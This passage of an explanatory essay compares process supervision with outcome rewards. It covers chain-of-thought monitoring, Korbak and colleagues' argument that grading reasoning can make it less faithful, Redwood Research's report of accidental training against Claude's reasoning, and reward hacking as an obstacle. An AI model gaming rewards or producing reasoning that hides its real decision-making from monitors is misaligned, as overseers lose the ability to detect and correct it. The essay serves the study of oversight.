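Two other papers describe the research field more broadly. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that successful uses of PRMs in reinforcement learning for language models were still limited, and named reward hacking as a key obstacle. In 2026, Palandye and colleagues wrote that recent studies of reinforcement learning with programmed checks "almost exclusively reward the final answer".

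| Verdict | Meaning it assumes | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit, 2023: its product is "built using process supervision" | Human-understandable decomposition | How other companies trained the models inside it |
| *Stop Summation*, 2025: few successes with PRMs in reinforcement learning | Step grading, as a training reward | Whether developers use PRMs to select answers |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026: R1 has only outcome rewards | Step grading | Rewards for other properties of the reasoning |
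| *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026: DeepSeek dropped PRMs | Step grading | Graders that score a whole proof |
| Palandye and colleagues, 2026: recent studies reward final answers | Step grading | What companies do without publishing |

These five verdicts agree more than they seem to. Step grading did not become the main reward for the reasoning models whose training is public, and Elicit's claim is about something else. None of the five is about outcome-free training, so we can't tell from them whether developers removed the incentive to tamper with later feedback.

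### When the meanings give opposite advice

Since o1, some developers and researchers have come to favour leaving the chain of thought ungraded. They want to read it for warning signs, and rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can make that text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. This puts them at odds with advocates of step grading, who would have developers grade the reasoning.

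Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made the fullest public case for monitoring. They use "process supervision" more broadly than OpenAI did in 2023, to mean any training that shapes the reasoning directly. Their examples include rewarding valid steps, but also making the text shorter, changing its style or keeping offensive content out of it. R1's language reward would count under this definition, although it doesn't measure whether a step is right.

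They do not ask for a ban on process supervision, which they think might lead models to reason in safer ways and could help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They accept that a developer might reasonably choose it if it greatly improved a model's alignment and made the reasoning only slightly less informative. They also warn that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods. They mainly ask developers to measure how informative the reasoning is, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and consider them when making decisions about training and release. Readers still couldn't tell from these results which rewards had shaped the reasoning.

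In 2023, Anthropic wanted to study training that rewarded AI systems only for the efficacy and comprehensibility of their processes. By 2026, giving the reward access to the reasoning was considered a mistake. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this happened by accident in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident. Redwood argues that the same lapse with a more powerful system would endanger the safe development of AI. The 8% figure shows how often the reward had access to the reasoning, but not what the reward measured.

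Training that leaves the reasoning ungraded usually still rewards the final answer, so the two policies can conflict. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that much more training on outcomes could make the reasoning drift away from readable English. The designers of the iron-supplement assistant could choose among several rewards.

| What earns the reward | Is the reasoning graded? | Do results enter the reward? |
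|---|---|---|
| People judge each line of reasoning, and each line gets only its own mark | Yes | No |
| The recommendation agrees with a textbook | No | Yes, as a checked answer |
| The person feels better six months later | No | Yes |
| An overseer approves the recommendation in advance, without seeing the reasoning | No | No |

Only the overseer who never sees the reasoning satisfies both policies, but that overseer lacks what may be the best evidence of whether a recommendation is any good. In Karnofsky's scheme, the overseers examine the reasoning before they choose the proposal they like best, so training would favour reasoning that reads well to them. A commenter on the MONA blog post suggested applying the method to the chain of thought itself. A person, helped by AI systems that argue for each side, would choose the better of two possible next steps and would mark down any step they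 couldn't follow, even a correct one. This could be outcome-free, but it is the kind of grading that advocates of monitoring want to avoid.

Developers could instead have one overseer approve recommendations while a separate monitor reads the reasoning without affecting the reward. This separation would still be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may also change the reasoning. If developers use the monitor's findings to fix their training and then retrain, the monitor will also gradually influence which kinds of reasoning persist from one model to the next.
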